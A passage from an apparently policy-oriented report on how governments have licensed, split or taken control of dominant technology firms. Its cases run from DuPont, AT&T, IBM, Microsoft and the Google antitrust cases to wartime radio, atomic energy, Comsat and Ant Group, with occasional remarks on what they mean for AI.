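The Japanese and French cases alone don't show that licensing works and national champions fail, because Japan also protected its market, subsidised research and started with several strong electronics companies. Shimamoto gives most of the credit to competition among those companies. He compares computers with airliners, where MITI did get a single national company in 1959. That company paid manufacturers their expenses plus a profit, so they had little reason to cut costs, and by the 1969 financial year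 it had accumulated a deficit of 8.6 billion yen. The same ministry sponsored both industries, so the comparison is decent evidence that the lack of competition was a large part of the French problem too.

### What the licences could transfer

In all four cases the government was sharing technology that already existed. I.G. had developed Buna S before the war, and the patents in the Bell decree had an average of about seven and a half years left. The terms were less generous for later inventions. Bell could charge royalties on them, and IBM's promise to include future patents lasted only five years. None of the licences gave competitors access to the leader's laboratory or its unfinished work. If Bell Labs had been improving its research methods very quickly, free access to its old patents would have done little to stop it from pulling further ahead.

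Most of what the governments shared was also in written form. A patent specification can go to a hundred companies at little cost, but know-how usually spreads only when people move between companies or work together for a long time. The rubber decree mentioned know-how, but the officials who ran the programme still had trouble getting it from one American company to another. Bell was more successful with the transistor because its engineers taught the licensees. Model weights would be an intermediate case, since a rival could use a copy without learning how to train the next model.

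The companies that benefited most had their own engineers. Goodyear knew how to make tyres before it had Buna S, Canon had already built a copier, and Hitachi already understood computers. They could fill in much of what the patents left out, although the Japanese computer makers still looked for help abroad. A licence would have been worth much less to a company without that expertise.

Licensing was slow to help even capable rivals. Only the rubber decree came within months, and only because of a war. Xerox settled after about three years and Bell after seven, and Japan got its patents four years after IBM first sought a way to send its royalties home. The licensees then had to design products, build factories and find customers. Bell, Xerox and IBM were still far enough ahead for licensing to matter when it came, but it would have come too late for a government worried about what a leader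 might do within a few months.

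## Cases in which governments split a leader or tried to

A licence leaves the leader's business in one piece, as it did with Bell in 1956. Structural separation puts the bottleneck, meaning the thing rivals can't do without, and the business that competes with those rivals under different owners. The bottleneck's owner then has much less reason to shut rivals out.

To split a firm, though, the government has to find a place to divide it and finish before the technology changes. It managed this with DuPont and AT&T but failed with IBM and Microsoft, and so far it has failed twice with Google.

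### DuPont, 1907 to 1912

At the turn of the twentieth century, DuPont and its subsidiaries controlled nearly two-thirds of the American explosives market, according to the magazine Distillations. The company had bought many of its competitors. Hagley's *Company Chronology* dates the Justice Department's suit to 31 July 1907, and the US Circuit Court for the District of Delaware (1911) ruled against DuPont. Most customers had some choice because other firms also sold dynamite, but the Army and Navy had less. They made only part of the smokeless powder they needed, the propellant for modern guns, and DuPont was the only large private supplier of the rest.

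The US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Final Decree* (1912) divided the trust's plants among three companies. DuPont kept eight dynamite plants and seven black blasting powder plants. A new company, soon called Hercules, got three dynamite plants and seven blasting powder plants, and a second, Atlas, got four dynamite plants and five blasting powder plants. DuPont also had to supply Hercules with a plant that could make 950,000 pounds of smokeless powder a year for sporting guns. But DuPont kept both plants that made "Government smokeless powder", at Carney's Point and Haskell in New Jersey.

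Writers on the case often report that the armed forces asked for this exception. The decree confirms that DuPont kept the whole military business, but it doesn't explain why or mention the Army or the Navy. I find the story plausible because the court could have given one of the two sites to Hercules and chose not to.

Most of DuPont was fairly easy to divide because it had grown by acquisition, and a dynamite plant in Michigan could run without one in California. The laboratory was harder to divide, so the decree required DuPont to let both new companies use its facilities for "experimentation, development of the art and scientific research" for at least five years, at a reasonable cost. This requirement went further than any of the later licensing orders.

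The three companies also began with the same owners, because DuPont's shareholders received the stock of Hercules and Atlas. The 27 companies and individuals that the court held responsible had to take half of their shares without votes. For five years the three companies could not share directors or acquire one another's plants. The government had proposed the plan and the defendants did not object, so the court did not have to impose a split on a company that was still fighting it. DuPont later supplied the Allies with much of their smokeless powder in the First World War, using the business that the court had left whole.

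### AT&T, 1974 to 1984

By the 1970s the Bell System had more than a million employees. Schnitzer and Watzinger put its share of both local and long-distance telephone service at over 85%, and its share of telephone equipment at 82%. The bottleneck for competitors was Bell's local network, the wires that ran from each home or office to the nearest exchange. MCI, for example, could send calls between Chicago and St Louis over its own microwave towers, but it needed Bell's local wires at both ends.

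The Justice Department sued in November 1974. It mainly alleged that Bell had obstructed long-distance rivals that wanted to connect to its local networks, that it had made it hard for customers to attach other manufacturers' telephones and switchboards, and that its local companies had favoured Western Electric over other willing suppliers when they bought equipment.

Regulators had tried for years to address some of these problems. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told Bell to let customers attach other companies' devices. Bell then required those customers to rent a protective connecting device from Bell, which it said would keep faulty equipment from damaging the network. A regulator could examine that claim and perhaps reject it, but Bell knew more about its network than any regulator and could always raise another technical objection. The Justice Department therefore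 wanted to remove Bell's motive for objecting.

The case moved slowly. The first judge fell ill, and Harold Greene took over in 1978. The trial opened on 15 January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president.

Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asked the Justice Department to drop the suit against AT&T. He told a Senate committee in March that AT&T's network was the country's most important network for its strategic forces. The Pentagon relied on one company to plan the network from end to end and to restore service after an attack, and it doubted that several companies could do this as effectively. The Commerce Department also wanted the case dropped.

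Much the same argument had helped to save Western Electric in the 1950s. This time the attorney general and his deputy had stepped aside because of past connections to Bell companies, so the decision fell to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who had just taken over the Antitrust Division. Baxter refused to dismiss the case and promised to litigate it "to the eyeballs". The dispute reached Reagan, who did not order him to stop. A less stubborn official might well have given in, and I wouldn't read Reagan's inaction as a considered ruling that competition mattered more than defence.

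Baxter, who did not object to large companies as such, thought that a monopolist usually gains little by taking over a neighbouring market, because it can already collect its profit by charging a high price for its monopoly product. Bell was different because regulators kept it from charging the full monopoly price for local lines. It therefore had a reason to seek that profit in long distance or equipment, where it could use its local lines to keep rivals out. It could also book some of the costs of its competitive businesses as costs of local service and recover them from local customers. On this theory, the government should put the regulated monopoly in one set of companies and the competitive businesses in another.

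Several features of the telephone business made that possible. The local companies were already separate legal entities with their own managers, accounts and state regulators. Long-distance calls passed from one network to the other at identifiable switches, so a local company could hand a call to MCI at about the same place as it handed one to AT&T. Telephones plugged into the network through a standard connection, and in the 1970s the FCC had set up a system for approving them. MCI and several equipment makers were also ready to compete as soon as Bell's local companies would deal with them on equal terms. Competition in long distance did not require a second set of wires to every house, which would have been wasteful.

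AT&T had growing reasons to settle. In 1980 a Chicago jury awarded MCI $1.8 billion in a private antitrust suit, though an appeals court later threw out the amount. In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the government's case and wrote that its evidence showed violations over a long period. AT&T also wanted to sell computers, which the 1956 decree prevented.

The two sides announced a settlement on 8 January 1982. AT&T would give up its 22 local companies and keep long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. In return, the government would lift the 1956 ban on AT&T entering other businesses. Greene approved the settlement that August after demanding changes, and on 1 January 1984 the local companies separated from AT&T in seven regional groups. They had to give every long-distance carrier connections equal to AT&T's, and they could not make equipment or carry long-distance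 calls.

The decree required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and in September 1982 Reagan set up a committee of industry executives to advise him on the same subject. These arrangements met part of Weinberger's objection without keeping AT&T together, which suggests that the government could do more than choose between breaking up the company and dismissing the case.

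The split also took a lot of work to administer. No natural distance separates local calls from long-distance ones, so the court divided Bell's territory into more than 160 areas and let the local companies carry calls only within them. The regional companies kept asking Greene for permission to enter new businesses, and he supervised the industry until Congress replaced the decree in 1996. Schnitzer and Watzinger argue that the split increased invention in the industry, but achieving it took nine years, and the court then oversaw it for another twelve.

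### IBM, 1969 to 1982

On the day he settled with AT&T, Baxter also dropped the case against IBM, calling it "without merit". The Johnson administration had filed the suit on its last business day, in January 1969. At the time, IBM sold most of the country's mainframe computers. Its customers had written their programs for its System/360 machines and might have to rewrite all of them to switch manufacturers. The government accused IBM of protecting this position by selling hardware, software and support as one package and by offering special low-priced machines to undercut particular competitors.

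The Justice Department wanted to split IBM into several competing computer companies, but the case ended before a judge decided how. There was no obvious way to do it, because IBM had designed the System/360 as a single family of machines that ran the same software, which was a large part of why customers liked it. The government could have given each successor the whole design, creating several copies of IBM, or divided the design among them, in which case customers would have lost some of the compatibility they had paid for.

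The IBM trial began in 1975, took about 700 days in court and produced more than 100,000 pages of transcript. Meanwhile, Digital Equipment and others sold smaller computers to customers who might once have rented time on a mainframe, and Amdahl sold mainframes that ran IBM's software. Apple started selling personal computers in 1977. IBM released its own in August 1981, five months before the case ended, with an operating system from a small company called Microsoft. The government had to prove a monopoly in a market it had defined in the 1960s, and that definition fit the industry less well each year.

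Even so, the suit may have influenced IBM. In June 1969, five months after the complaint, IBM announced that it would start charging separately for much of its software, which helped independent software companies sell theirs. IBM had other reasons to do this, including the rising cost of writing programs, so it is uncertain how much the suit contributed. I found no sign that the military lobbied for IBM as it had for Bell.

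### Microsoft, 1998 to 2001

Microsoft controlled a bottleneck, the Windows operating system. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people had it, and people bought Windows because most programs ran on it. Netscape's web browser threatened Microsoft's position because programs written to run inside a browser might one day work on any operating system. The US government sued Microsoft in May 1998 over the tactics it had used against Netscape.

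Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson wanted to avoid another IBM case, so he limited each side to twelve witnesses. In June 2000, just over two years after the complaint, he ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-systems company and an applications company. The applications company would have received Office and Internet Explorer. It would have had a reason to offer Office on rival operating systems, which might have helped those systems attract users. Jackson suspended the order while Microsoft appealed, and it never took effect.

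In June 2001 the appeals court unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but it threw out the break-up order and other parts of the ruling. Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters during the case, and the appeals court removed him from it. The court told the next judge to consider whether Microsoft was a unified company, since courts had mostly broken up firms that had grown through mergers. It also told the judge to look for a clearer causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before ordering a break-up. Google's lawyers used both points effectively two decades later.

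The Bush administration announced in September that it would no longer seek to split Microsoft. Later that month, the new judge ordered the parties to speed up settlement talks because of the 11 September attacks. O'Keefe treats this as only a minor case of national security influencing antitrust. The parties settled in November. The settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers promote rival software and to disclose technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows.

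The appeals court acknowledged the problem of delay, writing that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By then Internet Explorer had overtaken Netscape, the competitor at the centre of the suit, which had sold itself to AOL. No remedy could restore the browser market of 1995. Delay had a different effect in the IBM case, where new competitors had made a break-up look unnecessary.

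Microsoft's next serious challengers came from web search and mobile phones. Google incorporated four months after the government sued Microsoft. The case may have helped Google by making Microsoft more cautious, as some people think, but Microsoft was also slow to understand search, and it's hard to separate the two effects.

### Google's search monopoly, 2020 to now

Most people use whichever search engine their phone or browser opens. Google paid Apple, other phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers billions of dollars to be that default. The extra searches gave Google more data about what people click on, which it used to improve its results, and its rivals had too few searches to keep up. The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly.

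The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser, and to provide for a later sale of the Android operating system. Donald Trump's first administration had filed the suit. During the 2024 campaign he suggested that Google could be made fairer without a break-up, but his second administration's Justice Department still asked for the sale of Chrome. Mehta refused both sales in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September. He wrote that the plaintiffs had "overreached", because Google had not used either asset to impose the illegal restraints. The government could split off Bell's local networks because Bell had used them to exclude rivals, but Google had excluded its rivals through contracts, which selling Chrome would not have undone.

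Mehta banned exclusive deals and limited Google's default agreements to one year. He let Google keep paying for placement because banning the payments could have seriously harmed some of the browser developers and other partners that relied on them.

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, strongly influenced Mehta's reasoning. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote. No witness at the liability trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing focused on them. Mehta thought they might change the market, though they had not yet taken share from Google, and he said judges should be humble about predicting technology. This gave him reason to be cautious, but also to extend the order beyond search so that Google could not use its dominance there to win the chatbot market. The ban on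 exclusive deals therefore covers Google's Gemini app as well.

The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December, requires Google to share data with "qualified competitors" at marginal cost. They can get a list of the web pages in Google's index, with each page's address, its spam score, and the times Google first saw it and last visited it. Google must also share, at least twice, the data on users' searches and clicks that it uses to build two of its ranking systems. It does not have to share its algorithms or its trained language models, so competitors still need to know how to build a search engine.

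Google must also supply those competitors with finished search results for five years. They can use these results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to give them an incentive to build their own systems. Google can restrict automated copying of the results. The judgment lasts six years.

An AI developer can qualify for this help. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment, Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble recertifying each year. An applicant must meet data security standards, plan to compete, and pose no risk to US national security. Mehta also rejected the government's attempt to cover every product that uses generative AI. The order applies to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, so it would leave out an AI system that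 Google used only for its own research.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states followed on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In its May brief, Google asked the court to throw out the entire monopoly ruling (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, 2026). In July, the enforcers defended that ruling but asked the court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides wanted the case heard quickly and jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

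The existing remedies are also still in dispute. In October, Google told Mehta's court that the enforcers were demanding measures that went beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Data sharing requires continuing cooperation from Google, which doesn't want to share, and arguments over the details could take up much of the six years.

### Google's advertising technology, 2023 to now

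The second Google case is about the software that places advertisements on websites. A publisher uses an ad server to manage its advertising space, and an ad exchange runs an auction for the space while the page loads. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. The Department of Justice (2025) sued in January 2023, alleging that Google had weakened competitors for over 15 years by making acquisitions and manipulating auctions. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. Publishers had to use Google's ad server to get full access to the advertisers on its exchange.

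A split looked more promising in this case because DFP and AdX were separate products, and Google had used one to favour the other. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX within a year and publish the code for DFP's final auction, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP after three years if competition had not returned. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) quotes the department's warning that Google could otherwise keep manipulating its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". Google replied that its exchange handled 55 million requests a second and that breaking up such a system would be risky.

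Judge Brinkema refused to order a sale on 2 September 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that she thought a split would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same thing. She also accepted Google's argument that courts don't order divestitures for illegal tying, and she faulted the government for not having a buyer ready. Potential buyers had testified that they were interested, but they couldn't commit without inspecting the business. Any government would find it hard to meet that standard before it had won the right to a sale.

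Brinkema also considered AI, writing that it could "threaten the stability and growth" of the advertising at issue, although she acknowledged that it had made less headway there than in search. Montoya thinks this sort of reasoning already looks wrong in the search case, where AI seems to be strengthening Google. Alphabet, Google's parent, gained 45% in market value in the year after Mehta's ruling. Investors were also excited about Google's own AI products, so the gain is weak evidence about the remedies. But it fits Montoya's point that an incumbent can benefit from the technology that a judge expects to weaken it.

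Google must now make its exchange and ad server work with competing products and may not favour itself when it bids on behalf of advertisers. The Department of Justice (2026) called this a significant victory and said it was still considering its options. The order lasts six years, though Montoya says the plaintiffs had proposed 15. Google has appealed, as Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* noted in October.

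The European Commission took a different view of the same conduct and fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Commission's position that only the sale of part of the business would solve the problem. Google's American victory therefore does not settle whether it can keep the business together.

American enforcers have tried three times in the current round of cases to break up a major technology company and lost each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third loss was the FTC's suit, filed in December 2020, to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not shown Meta still had a monopoly, because people were by then spending so much time on TikTok and YouTube. Cases against Amazon and Apple are waiting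 for trial.

### How long the cases took

The length of a case depends on whether one counts to the order or settlement, or to the split itself. Microsoft's break-up order came quickly but never took effect. AT&T settled after seven years and took two more to separate its local companies. In both splits that went through, the company had stopped resisting, so splitting a leader that keeps resisting may take longer.

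| Case | Suit filed | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | July 1907 | Court ordered a three-way split, June 1912 | 4 years 10 months |
| IBM | January 1969 | Government dropped the suit, January 1982 | Almost 13 years |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Settlement, January 1982; separation, January 1984 | 7 years 1 month to settle; 9 years 1 month to separate |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Break-up order, June 2000; reversal, June 2001 | 2 years to the order; 3 years 1 month to the reversal |
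| Google (search) | October 2020 | Final judgment without a sale, December 2025; both sides appealed | 5 years 1 month |
| Meta | December 2020 | FTC lost at trial, November 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | Judge refused to order a sale, September 2026; Google appealed | 3 years 7 months |

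## Cases in which governments took control of the technology

The break-up cases went through the courts, where the government usually had to prove that the firm had broken the law. A government that wants control of a technology can use other powers, such as wartime authority, a new statute or the licences a firm needs to operate. These powers can work much faster and don't require the firm to have done anything wrong. Officials rarely do the work themselves after taking control, and in the four cases below the state ended up relying on private companies or contractors.

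### Radio, 1917 to 1919

Before the First World War, American Marconi, an affiliate of the British Marconi company, was the largest radio company in the United States. It equipped ships and was building high-power stations to send messages across the oceans. On 6 April 1917, the day the country entered the war, President Woodrow Wilson told the Navy to take over every station it needed and allowed it to close the rest. His order, *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), relied on a 1912 radio law, so he did not have to ask Congress. The Navy took over 59 commercial stations, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

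The war also ended a patent deadlock. A court had ruled that the three-element vacuum tube, the key component of newer radios, infringed a Marconi patent, but Marconi could not make the tube without permission from the owners of another patent. During the war the government let its suppliers use anyone's inventions, and patent owners could only sue the government for damages afterwards. According to the FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941), manufacturers combined these inventions into radiotelephone transmitters that were good enough for military use. The arrangement amounted to a very fast form of compulsory licensing, but lasted only as long as the emergency.

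Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, wanted the navy to keep control of radio permanently. He bought most of the country's commercial coastal stations during the war and then asked Congress to approve a government monopoly (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). One congressman rebuked him for spending public money on stations after a committee had refused to authorise the purchase. The committee unanimously shelved his bill in January 1919, and in July Wilson approved returning the remaining stations to their owners on 1 March 1920.

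Daniels had also tried to keep technology away from British Marconi by buying it. In May 1918 the Navy paid $1.6 million for the stations and patents of Federal Telegraph, a Californian company that made powerful arc transmitters. The Navy could already use the patents, so the main purpose was to deny them to the British. Aitken (1985) found in *The Continuous Wave* that about $600,000 of the money went to a company that Federal's own president controlled, without the knowledge of some of his fellow directors. The purchase also failed to cut the British off from arc transmitters, because an engineer who knew how to build them had been working in Britain since 1913. In 1921 the Navy gave the patents back for nothing and kept only a licence.

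By then officials were more worried about General Electric's Alexanderson alternator. It produced a continuous radio wave, which was much better for long-distance messages than the bursts from Marconi's spark transmitters. In early 1919 British Marconi, which wanted exclusive rights, offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, and then another $1 million towards development costs.

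General Electric's lead was substantial, but perhaps not decisive. German and French engineers had built their own alternators. Ernst Alexanderson, the inventor, admitted in a memorandum that a competitor could replace any single part of his system. He thought its strength was that one company controlled the complete system and had the engineers and factories to support it. A buyer of the patents alone would have got much less.

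Lieutenant Commander Stanford Hooper, who ran the Navy's radio division, heard about the negotiations from a friend at General Electric. On 8 April he and Rear Admiral William Bullard met the company's executives in New York, appealed to their patriotism as Americans and asked them not to sell. During the lunch break Bullard told Owen Young, a vice-president, that Wilson wanted to stop the sale, and that this was a state secret.

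Young later cited this message as the origin of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), but it is doubtful that Wilson sent it in that form. Aitken points out that only three days earlier, Bullard had told Hooper he had "no inkling" what the president's vague instructions about radio referred to. Young also had a reason not to question the message closely, since the conversation was leading to a deal that might suit his company. Either way, General Electric broke off the sale after an appeal to patriotism, without a formal order.

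General Electric had now lost its main customer for the alternator, which had cost more than $1 million to develop. Young and the Navy officers therefore planned a new American company that would use the alternators to carry international messages. In a draft agreement finished on 30 May, the Navy promised to urge Congress to give the new company a monopoly of long-distance radio, and the new company would license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. Daniels would not sign until he had consulted his colleagues, because the plan seemed to create a private monopoly, and General Electric went ahead without him.

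It still had to buy out the British. American Marconi was in a weak position because the Navy held its long-distance stations and was threatening to remove the alternator from one of them. The government's Shipping Board also demanded proof, which the company could not give, that Americans owned most of its shares. The company's president told shareholders in a circular, reprinted in Wireless Age's *A New and Powerful Wireless Company* (1919), that the government's objections were such as to "command our respect and compel our compliance".

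British Marconi bargained hard over the price. General Electric first offered $5 a share, while the British asked for £2, which was more than the market price in London. On 5 September British Marconi sold 364,826 American Marconi shares. General Electric had set aside $2.5 million for these shares and the new company, RCA. American Marconi's other shareholders could exchange each share for one RCA preferred share with a face value of $5 and one common share. These were fairly ordinary merger terms, although British Marconi would not have sold without the political pressure.

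British Marconi also got access to the alternators. In July Bullard accepted that General Electric would probably sell the company some, and asked only that the Americans get an agreement on message traffic in return. The Navy had prevented British Marconi from controlling the technology but no longer tried to stop it from using the alternators.

RCA was founded on 17 October 1919. Its directors had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its stock. Bullard represented the government at board meetings. Nearly everyone at American Marconi kept their jobs, including its general manager, Edward Nally, who became RCA's president. For the staff, the change meant "a different company name on the pay check", according to a description Howeth quotes.

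The patent deadlock had returned after the war, so the Navy urged General Electric and AT&T to settle it. They licensed their radio patents to each other in July 1920, and Westinghouse joined the group a year later. General Electric made 60% of the radio equipment that RCA sold, and Westinghouse made the other 40%.

The Navy soon regretted how much power it had helped RCA gain. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or services. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that people inside RCA were determined to have a monopoly. Young asked for patience. Daniels had never signed the agreement containing the free licensing that the Navy had expected, so Hooper could do little except write more letters. The FTC later reported that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the radio industry, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*.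 The Justice Department eventually sued, and in a 1932 consent decree General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their RCA shares.

### Atomic energy, 1946 and 1954

The American government paid for the atomic bomb from the start, whereas private companies had paid to develop the alternator. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, cost about $2 billion. The Army owned the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium. When Congress created a state monopoly in 1946, it therefore had very little private property to take.

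Private organisations still did most of the work. DuPont designed, built and ran the Hanford plant, Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the buildings and machinery and covered the costs, while the contractors supplied the managers and workers. The Army had used this arrangement for munitions since 1940, and at the wartime peak private operators ran 77 government-owned ordnance plants. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs and gave the government the rights to its inventions on the project.

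After the war Congress argued about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned all the country's fissionable material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb) and nearly all the facilities that could make it. Private companies could mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to pass it on.

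The ban on private patents covered inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind and promised their owners fair compensation. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the Commission. Information about making weapons, producing the material or using it for power became secret by default, even if a private researcher had worked it out without government help.

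The main private claims concerned research done before the project. In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome discovered that slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at causing many nuclear reactions. They held an American patent on the process, which the wartime reactors used. The government paid them $300,000 for it in 1953, eight years after the first bomb. The payment was tiny compared with the project's cost, and the inventors had to split it among themselves and their lawyers.

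When the Commission took over in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 civilian government workers and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. The contractor employees had most of the practical knowledge. Many of the best-known scientists had already gone back to universities. Robert Oppenheimer had left Los Alamos in October 1945, though he later chaired the Commission's scientific advisory committee.

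DuPont also wanted to leave, and General Electric replaced it at Hanford in September 1946. Because the government owned the plant, it could change contractors. But it still needed a company with enough good engineers to run the plant, and it could not simply order one to stay. In 1950 the Commission asked DuPont to return and build more reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont agreed, again for a dollar.

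The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology gave it firm control at home but did not keep other countries from catching up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut it off from further information. It tested its own bomb in 1952.

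Government ownership also discouraged companies from investing in nuclear power. An electricity company could not own a power reactor or the fuel for it, and much of the information it would have needed was secret. Congress changed this in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which President Dwight Eisenhower signed in August. By then the Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its electricity grid, and American officials worried about losing the lead in peaceful uses as well.

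Companies could now build and own reactors under licence from the Commission. The government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to them until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership. Inventors could patent civilian reactor technology, but Congress worried that the wartime contractors had gained a head start at public expense. The Commission could therefore require the owner of any patent applied for in the next five years to license it to competitors. Weapons remained a government monopoly.

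Private companies were slow to build nuclear power plants. The government owned the reactor at the first full-scale American plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, although a local electricity company ran it. Insurers would not cover the cost of a severe accident, so that year Congress promised up to $500 million of government cover per accident. The first large privately funded plant, Dresden in Illinois, began supplying power in 1960.

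The arrangement in which the government owns plants and private firms operate them has lasted much longer than the government monopoly on reactors. The US Department of Energy, which is now responsible for the weapons programme, still runs almost all its national laboratories this way. The arrangement lets a government control a technology without making every engineer a civil servant. But to use it for AI, a government would first have to acquire or build the data centres, which private companies have mostly paid for so far.

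### Satellite communications, 1962

AT&T built the communications satellite Telstar at its own expense and paid NASA about $3 million to launch it on 10 July 1962. Within a day, Telstar had carried television pictures across the Atlantic. AT&T wanted to follow it with dozens of satellites and run an international service with foreign telephone authorities. Seven weeks after the launch, President John F. Kennedy signed a law that gave that business to a new company, Comsat.

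People had been arguing for more than a year about who should own such a system, so the law was not a sudden response to Telstar. The FCC had at first favoured a joint venture of the companies that already carried international messages. AT&T would probably have dominated the venture, because it handled nearly all of the country's overseas telephone calls. The case for AT&T was fairly strong, since it had the money, the engineers and working relationships with foreign telephone authorities, and the FCC already regulated it.

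Opponents thought AT&T had a conflict of interest. It owned a large share of the undersea telephone cables, and cheap satellite links might make those cables less valuable. To protect the cables, it could build satellites slowly or charge too much for them. The Justice Department also worried that AT&T would favour Western Electric, as it had with telephones, and shut other aerospace companies out of the business.

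Another objection was that taxpayers had paid for the rockets, the launch sites and much of the research that made satellites possible, even though AT&T had paid for Telstar. Senator Estes Kefauver and his allies called private ownership a giveaway. The Kennedy administration also wanted, for diplomatic reasons, a single global system that would include poor countries, while a company seeking profit would naturally start with the busy routes to Europe.

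AT&T did not have a decisive lead anyway. NASA was paying RCA and the aircraft manufacturer Hughes to build competing satellites. AT&T's plan relied on satellites that moved across the sky, so each ground station had to track them and switch from one to the next. Hughes was working on a satellite in a much higher orbit that would stay above the same part of the Earth. Many engineers doubted it would work well for telephone calls, because the signal had so far to travel, but Hughes had one working in 1963.

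Kefauver's group wanted the government to own the satellite system and filibustered the Communications Satellite Act in the Senate. On 14 August 1962 the Senate voted 63 to 27 to cut off debate, the first time it had done so since 1927. It then passed the bill by 66 votes to 11, and Kennedy signed it on 31 August.

The law set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to run the American side of an international system. AT&T could own shares, but the communications companies together could hold no more than half of them. These companies elected six of the 15 directors, and no single company could vote for more than three. The public shareholders elected another six, and the president appointed the remaining three with the Senate's consent. The FCC had to make sure Comsat bought its equipment competitively and gave all communications companies fair access to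 the satellites.

Comsat sold its first shares in 1964 and raised $200 million. AT&T bought about 29% of the company for roughly $58 million, paying the same price per share as other buyers. AT&T got no compensation for losing the chance to run its own international satellite system, because Congress had closed off a future business without taking any existing property. The company kept Telstar and its patents, and launched a second Telstar in 1963.

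The law that created Comsat did not transfer AT&T's engineers to it. Most of them stayed at Bell Labs, and Comsat hired its leaders elsewhere. Its first president, Joseph Charyk, had been under secretary of the Air Force. Comsat could manage without AT&T's team because other companies could build satellites. It chose Hughes to build its first, Early Bird, which went into service in 1965. If only AT&T had been able to build a working satellite, the law would have left Comsat dependent on AT&T.

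AT&T remained powerful as Comsat's largest customer. It could send a call through a cable it partly owned or rent a satellite circuit, and regulators spent years arguing with the companies about how much traffic should go by cable and how much by satellite. Congress had kept AT&T from controlling the satellites, but AT&T still had the conflict of interest that worried people in 1962.

### Ant Group and Alibaba, 2020 to 2023

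The Chinese government did not take Alibaba or Ant Group away from their owners. Ant ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. It had grown out of Alibaba, an online retailer that still owned a third of it. Jack Ma had founded Alibaba and controlled Ant. Neither company had a decisive lead in the strict sense, because Tencent's WeChat was a strong competitor in payments and Alibaba had rivals in online shopping. But millions of merchants and many smaller banks had come to depend on them.

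Ant planned to sell about $34 billion of shares in November 2020, which would have been the largest initial share sale in history. On 24 October Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing regulators of holding back innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him and two Ant executives on 2 November and published draft rules for online lending the same day. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing. Ant then halted the Hong Kong part of the sale.

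Newspapers reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, personally decided to stop the sale. The speech may have provoked him, but regulators also had a serious reason to worry. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans, but banks and other investors provided about 98% of the money. Ant collected fees and lost little if borrowers failed to repay. The draft rules would have required online lenders to provide at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks, which would have made Ant's business much less profitable.

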